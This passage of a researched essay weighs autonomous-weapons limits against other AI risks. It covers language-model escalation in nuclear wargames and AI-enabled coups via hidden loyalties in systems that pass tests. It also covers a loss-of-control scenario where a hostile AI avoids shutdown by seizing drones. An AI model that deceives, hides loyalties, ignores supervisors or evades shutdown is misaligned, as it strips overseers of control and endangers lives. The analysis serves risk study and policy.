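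The other routes could mislead a human who still makes the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the report. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Faster weapons would shorten that time, and false information from several AI systems at once could make a false alarm look confirmed.

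Kimball also warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and so provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he gives no source, and India's air force denied hitting a suspected nuclear site at Kirana Hills. A missile under human control could provoke the same response, so an agreement not to attack nuclear command systems would deal with this danger better than a limit on autonomy.

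### What language models do in simulated crises

Officials could also receive bad advice from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers study this by having models play national leaders in invented crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

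In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

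All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Random accidents in the game could replace a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps more severe, and they turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make a move more aggressive and that Payne's totals included them. It also points out that each model chose a nuclear strike or something more severe in at most about 11 percent of its moves.

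That figure is compatible with the 95 percent. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of being that severe, about 96 percent of games would contain at least one such move. The low rate per move is not very reassuring, because a real crisis also involves many decisions and one nuclear strike may be enough to start a larger war.

In a larger test, models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. In Payne's games it played against an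 opponent and could lose its position, while in the benchmark it answered one question at a time.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once could not know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect those countries' real policies.

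Neither study had human players for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, so escalation is not unique to machines. The models still explained their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability. An official who relied on the explanation might miss how aggressive the recommended action was.

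In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that models escalate because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they ran between two nuclear powers and consider the cause of escalation still unknown.

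Users can change how readily a language model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) told a model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, which lowered its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its answers less random lowered the score by 48 percent. They tested only one small model, and it still escalated somewhat. A commander who wanted aggressive advice could presumably write instructions with the opposite effect.

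Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would require a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe, before any wargame that relies on language models is used to inform policy. This is a sensible precaution because the results depend heavily on how the wargame is set up. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not require a safety case, because a model used only to advise leaders is decision-support software rather than an autonomous weapon.

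### Machines that obey a few people

A ruler who wants to seize unlimited power normally needs soldiers and police to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent special forces into parliament. Commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag lawmakers out but did not obey. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

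A leader could replace soldiers with armed machines that follow orders from a small group. If ordered to arrest rivals or fire on protesters, the machines would not refuse, warn the victims or change sides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues briefly warn that autonomous weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent "tyrannical use or sabotage".

The most detailed study is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power:

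- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that pass security tests and act on them after an army has deployed them.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development.

Only the first two need armed machines, and neither needs a machine that chooses its own targets in today's sense.

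The study assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people, not just better drones. Seizing power by military force would also require that armies had bought enough machines to overpower the remaining soldiers, and that one group controlled those machines without courts, rival commanders or the manufacturer being able to intervene. The first assumption is easier to accept than it was a few years ago. The others depend on how governments organise their forces, so they are not inevitable even if AI becomes extremely capable.

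Today's drones do not meet these conditions. They need people to repair, arm and transport them, and those people can refuse. Drones can kill demonstrators but are poor at guarding ministries or running a country. Still, a coup may not require replacing the whole army. If a small force seizes the capital quickly, other units may wait to see who wins.

Soldiers can also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him and the army opened fire on civilians. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. These safeguards all require someone other than the leader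 to decide what the machines may do.

A coup in one country would be a disaster for its people but not necessarily a global catastrophe. It would become one if the new rulers controlled a leading power and used AI to stay in charge indefinitely or to dominate other countries. This further step is uncertain, but the damage could last far longer than a war.

A treaty that required a person to approve every attack would preserve some of the old safeguard that people can refuse orders, because an army with 10,000 armed drones would still need many operators. The draft rules do not require this and would let one officer launch many weapons that find their own targets. The CCW also does not cover riots and similar unrest, though it covers wars, including civil wars for the parties that accepted a 2001 amendment. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the type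 most useful against a crowd. A leader planning a coup would probably ignore a treaty, but would find it harder to use these weapons if the army had never bought them.

### Whether an AI would need human weapons

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. One argument for giving autonomous weapons a low rank holds that they would make no difference to whether humanity survives this:

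1. If an AI turns weapons against people, they will try to stop it.
2. If they eventually succeed, the damage is limited, even if it is terrible, and people can learn from it.
3. If they never succeed, the AI is so capable that it could have obtained weapons by itself.
4. Access to existing weapons therefore never decides whether humanity survives.

An AI could gain power without weapons, through money, persuasion and political influence, and could pay people to do physical work for it. People have driven many species to extinction by taking their land, without hunting them. Even nuclear weapons might not kill everyone, since according to some analyses that Maas and colleagues cite, humanity would probably survive the death of over 90 percent of its population. An AI that attacked too early would also reveal itself, and governments might unite to shut down the computers it runs on.

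The third premise has a gap, however. Whether an AI can defeat humanity depends on what it has at the start as well as on how capable it is. People might fail to stop an AI because it already had weapons, even if it could not have built its own.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a hostile AI and shutting it down, until it has enough armed machines to protect itself. The table compares three systems.

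| AI system | Time needed without existing weapons | Time needed with them | Chance of avoiding shutdown without them | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelmingly capable | 1 month | 1 month | 90% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 73% |
| Weak | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | 0% | 0% |

The argument is right about the first and last systems. The intermediate one might be good at deception and hacking but unable to run a secret weapons factory, so a ready-made arsenal raises its chance of success about ninefold. It might only need to defend some data centres and power stations until it could build more machines, rather than defeat every army.

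How much this case matters depends largely on how long AI systems remain at the intermediate level. Existing weapons could matter a great deal if AI took years to go from weak to overwhelmingly capable while armies were automating, but they would have little time to matter if the change happened within weeks. Differences between countries' arsenals would help people, because an AI that took over one country's drones would still face other countries' drones.

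Under the second premise, limited harm matters less because humanity gets another chance. But a weaker AI with access to an arsenal could still kill millions of people. The survivors might then be less able to control the next system, or they might take the danger more seriously and regulate AI strictly. There is no comparable past event from which to judge which is more likely.

Experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether an AI would try to seize weapons. In Payne's games, Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but often acted more aggressively than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. The games allowed players to deceive each other, so their results show that a model can mislead an opponent, not that it would turn on its operators. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that a model might ignore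 a supervisor's direct order if it reasoned that the benefits of a nuclear strike outweighed the harm. The paper adds that no one can currently verify that an advanced model will not make such a choice in military use.

A limit on autonomous weapons would reduce this danger only partly. With fewer weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, a hostile AI would have less to take over. But whoever controls the radio link of a remotely piloted drone can fly it, so an AI that broke into the control station could take the pilot's place. Such a drone might even be easier to hijack than an autonomous one that accepts no commands after launch.

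Physical safeguards would therefore matter more than the legal category of the weapon. For example, a crew could keep warheads separate from drones until shortly before use, or a weapon could be built to fire only after someone closes a switch by hand. An AI could still bribe or deceive the crew, but it could not arm the weapons through software alone. The draft rules call for human control but do not require physical safeguards. An off switch that depends on the same software as the weapon would fail if an AI had taken over that software.

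## Whether effort is better spent on other AI risks

Someone can consider autonomous weapons very dangerous and still advise donors and researchers that extra money or time would do more good elsewhere. Hundreds of organisations and most governments already work on limiting these weapons, the main military powers refuse binding limits, and far more capable AI may arrive before any treaty does. People who compare causes this way call a problem "neglected" if few resources go to it and "tractable" if more resources would reduce it.

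### How much effort each field gets

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* counts 301 member organisations in 76 countries, but membership is a poor measure of effort because many members mainly do other work. They include Amnesty International, Privacy International and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists only six people on the campaign's own team, one of them a consultant. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its grants to members totalled just $232,280 over about ten months, or less than $9,000 for each of the 26 countries with national projects, and that total also covered regional and thematic projects.

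Other AI risks receive much more private money than autonomous weapons do. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Future of Life Institute works on both AI safety and autonomous weapons, but its *Financial Statements* do not show how much it spends on each.

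| Organisation | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | 481,000 Swiss francs spent, August to December 2025 | 6 |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in grants, 2025 | About 75 on AI safety |
| All funders on Manifund's list | About $566 million in 2025; $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | – |
| Future of Life Institute, both causes | $46.2 million spent, 2025 | – |

The campaign's figure covers five months because it only began running its own finances in August 2025. At that rate it would spend about $1.4 million a year, roughly one four-hundredth of what the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. The comparison is crude because it leaves out what governments, the ICRC and the campaign's members spend on the issue, as well as what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Manifund's total also counts some grants twice. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time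 on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. No similar count exists for autonomous weapons.

Private donors therefore neglect the weapons more than they neglect other AI risks. But a larger problem needs more money before it stops being neglected. In the earlier invented example, losing control of AI caused about 1,800 times as many expected deaths as the weapons. With 400 times as much money, AI safety would still get less per expected death, but it would get more if the chance of losing control were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The funding figures alone are therefore not enough to decide which cause should get additional money.

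### What more effort could achieve

The main powers' refusal to accept limits is a stronger reason to work on other AI risks. The CCW decides by consensus, so persuading one more small state changes little while those powers object. It would matter more in the General Assembly or in separate talks among willing states. The value of more campaigning therefore depends heavily on whether a government is prepared to lead negotiations outside the CCW.

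The same powers might also refuse a treaty on advanced AI. The United States has opposed even a non-binding resolution on military AI. But much work on other AI risks needs no treaty. If a researcher finds a better way to detect deception by an AI model, a company can use it without Russia's consent. Armies can also adopt better tests or physical safeguards on their own, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to help them.

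Timing also counts against a treaty. The CCW's last new protocol took three years from adoption to entry into force, so a protocol adopted in late 2028, when the expert group's mandate ends, might take effect around the end of 2031. If there were a 50 percent chance that AI advanced enough to make the protocol irrelevant would arrive first, the protocol's expected value would be halved. That reduction would change how the protocol ranks against another cause only if the two were already within a factor of two of each other. It would also apply to any slow treaty on advanced AI, which governments have not begun to draft.

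### Why Founders Pledge advised against focusing on a ban

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, accepted that a ban was a poor use of donors' money but did not conclude that they should leave the subject. He saw the chief danger as military AI making a war between great powers, including a nuclear war, more likely. Faster decisions leave less time to correct a mistake, officers may trust faulty software, and complex systems can fail unexpectedly. Armies rushing to beat a rival may also neglect the safety of more advanced AI.

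Ruhl thought this danger was neglected even though "killer robots" were famous. The largest campaign groups focused on harm to civilians, and the few researchers who studied escalation had little money. A treaty was the best-known remedy but not the most tractable. Founders Pledge therefore advised donors to focus on strategic risks and on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two countries. It recommended research and confidence-building measures over a legally binding ban.

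This advice is sound if the main danger is a war between the United States and China, but it is less useful against other dangers. An understanding between two navies would not stop a government from using armed drones against its own people, or protect villagers from a drone that searches nearby farmland for tanks. Donors who care most about those harms have more reason to support a treaty, especially one that bans autonomous weapons that target people.

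### Two confidence-building measures

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, defines confidence-building measures as actions that reduce hostility, prevent escalation and improve trust between rivals. They became popular during the Cold War and need not be binding. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) argues for using them with military AI on the grounds that all countries share an interest in avoiding unintended war, but it adds that they are "not a panacea".

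**An incidents agreement** would set rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for crewed warships, which forbade mock attacks on each other's ships. The United States and China have had understandings about encounters at sea and in the air since 2014 and 2015. But the 2014 text's definition of military vessels seems to exclude uncrewed ones, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. A new agreement could close that gap, add a hotline, and set aside areas where neither side would send autonomous systems.

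Such an agreement could cover all uncrewed systems, whether a remote pilot or software controls them. Neither side would then need to inspect the other's software, and that need is the main obstacle to verifying a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A "shoot second" promise is a public statement that a country's armed autonomous systems will return fire but will not fire first. A government can make this promise alone, without negotiation. It is also easier to keep with machines than with crewed ships, because a country that waits for the enemy to shoot may lose a drone but no lives.

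The promise works only if "fired upon" is defined narrowly. Otherwise, a patrol drone could mistake a sharp turn for an attack and shoot first as if returning fire. A safer rule would let it fire only after its sensors had detected a launch or a hit, though those detections can also be wrong. A rival cannot check the rule in advance, and both sides may later dispute who fired first. The promise would be least credible for weapons that protect radars or missile launchers, because an army that loses those in the first exchange may be unable to fire back.

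Very little money and time had gone into such details before 2023. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study them, and a German fund added $100,000 for a workshop with officials, officers and AI experts. Groups of participants imagined a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, each with different measures already in place. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. That is only an impression, but it supports Ruhl's view that the strategic side of the subject was neglected.

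### How the advice looks in 2026

Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, reviewed the 2022 advice in 2026 and thought the danger had become more immediate. He wrote that the prediction that battlefield decisions would become dangerously fast might already have come true in the American campaign in Iran. He also repeated the warning of a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Lerner's main evidence that the recommended work can succeed is the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge had funded unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts before the pledge, and a similar position became part of American law a few weeks after it. Lerner credits the pledge to years of patient work. The talks may well have helped, but the fact that they came first does not show that the pledge depended on them. Founders Pledge also has an interest in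 seeing work it funded judged a success.

The pledge concerns nuclear weapons, and Lerner cites no comparable agreement on autonomous ones. The American retreat from voluntary declarations on military AI also shows that even voluntary measures can be hard to agree on. Those declarations were meant for dozens of countries, however, so a private arrangement between two navies might still succeed.

### Weapons talks as a test for governing AI

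Anthony Aguirre responds to the practical argument by saying that work on autonomous weapons also helps with advanced AI. In both cases, rivals fear coming second, keep their work secret and build systems that nobody can fully predict. An agreement on advanced AI would probably need the consent of armed forces, yet many international bodies that deal with AI leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. Weapons talks therefore give governments rare practice at deciding what machines may and may not do, and at building institutions to enforce those limits.

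Aguirre also expected this to be the easiest such agreement to reach. He pointed out in 2020 that the public and most AI researchers disliked the weapons and that no strong interest group was pushing for them. Public opinion may not have changed much, but the war in Ukraine has since given armies and drone makers a strong interest in autonomy.

Critics of Aguirre's argument worried that a bad first agreement could make later ones harder to reach. If a rule required human approval for every attack, an official might click "confirm" without understanding the target. Governments and companies that had put up with a pointless rule might then trust the next proposal less. Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out in this way and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. The history of arms control supports both sides. The landmine ban provided a model for the ban on cluster munitions,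 but the recent withdrawals from the landmine ban may make governments doubt that such promises last.

When one critic asked what the landmine ban had taught anyone about advanced AI, Aguirre suggested the 1972 ban on biological weapons as a better comparison. That treaty established a strong norm, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it, and governments could learn from this that a ban on an easily hidden technology needs a way to detect cheating.

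The November 2026 result weakens the claim that weapons are the easy case. After 13 years of talks, governments could not agree even to negotiate a treaty on machines that many people find repellent. They might find it harder still to limit advanced AI, which promises far greater economic and military gains. But the consensus rule let a few opponents block the majority, so the result partly reflects how the CCW works and not only governments' willingness to limit AI. The talks also can't be called a failed precedent yet, because the drafting has two years left. Governments could still learn to avoid holding future AI talks in a forum where every participant has a veto.

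Another objection is that companies may build the most advanced AI for research or commercial services, beyond the reach of any arms treaty. Aguirre conceded that the weapons talks would matter less in that case, but thought it wise to prepare for several possibilities. As of 2026, companies build the leading models. A treaty can still affect companies through their governments. Members of the chemical weapons treaty, for example, must pass laws that bind their chemical industries. But a rule about how armies choose targets would not limit how a company trains a general-purpose model. The experience of negotiating such a rule might help with a treaty on AI companies, though most of the text would have to be new.

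The November result is no evidence either way on this objection. The Geneva conference dealt with weapons under the laws of war, and nobody there proposed limits on training advanced AI, so even a complete success would not have limited that training.

### Whether the causes compete

The practical argument assumes that effort spent on limiting weapons would otherwise go to other AI risks. This is mostly doubtful for money, because the campaign's listed donors are the city and canton of Geneva and the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and none of them is among Manifund's AI safety funders. But the foundation passes on other people's gifts, so some of the original donors might support both causes.

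Competition is more likely inside organisations that fund both causes. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund paid for the work at CNAS and also supports work on advanced AI, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. One donor provided 99 percent of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, so if the institute spends more on one cause, it may well have less for the other. The sums can still be small. The two grants to CNAS together equalled about 0.05 percent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants.

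The experts who work on autonomous weapons and those who could work on other AI risks are only partly the same people. Several of the campaign's staff came from humanitarian work or earlier disarmament campaigns, and few would otherwise be studying how to control advanced models. Specialists in verification, military AI and relations with China are scarcer and useful to both fields. At the CNAS workshop, the discussion of drones sometimes turned to the safety of frontier models, so an expert may be able to help both causes at once.

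Political attention is harder to measure. In 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and hundreds of scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. Interest in one subject evidently did not prevent interest in the other, although the release of better chatbots may have raised both. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its work to include software that proposes targets, which brings the campaign closer to wider debates about AI but gives its small team more to cover.

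Diplomats' time is the most plausible constraint. The 25 days of negotiations that Austria, Mexico and five other states proposed for 2027 would take about a tenth of a diplomat's working year, not counting preparation. Mexico also proposed the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, so a government can work on both issues, but a small country with only one or two disarmament diplomats in Geneva may have to choose between them.
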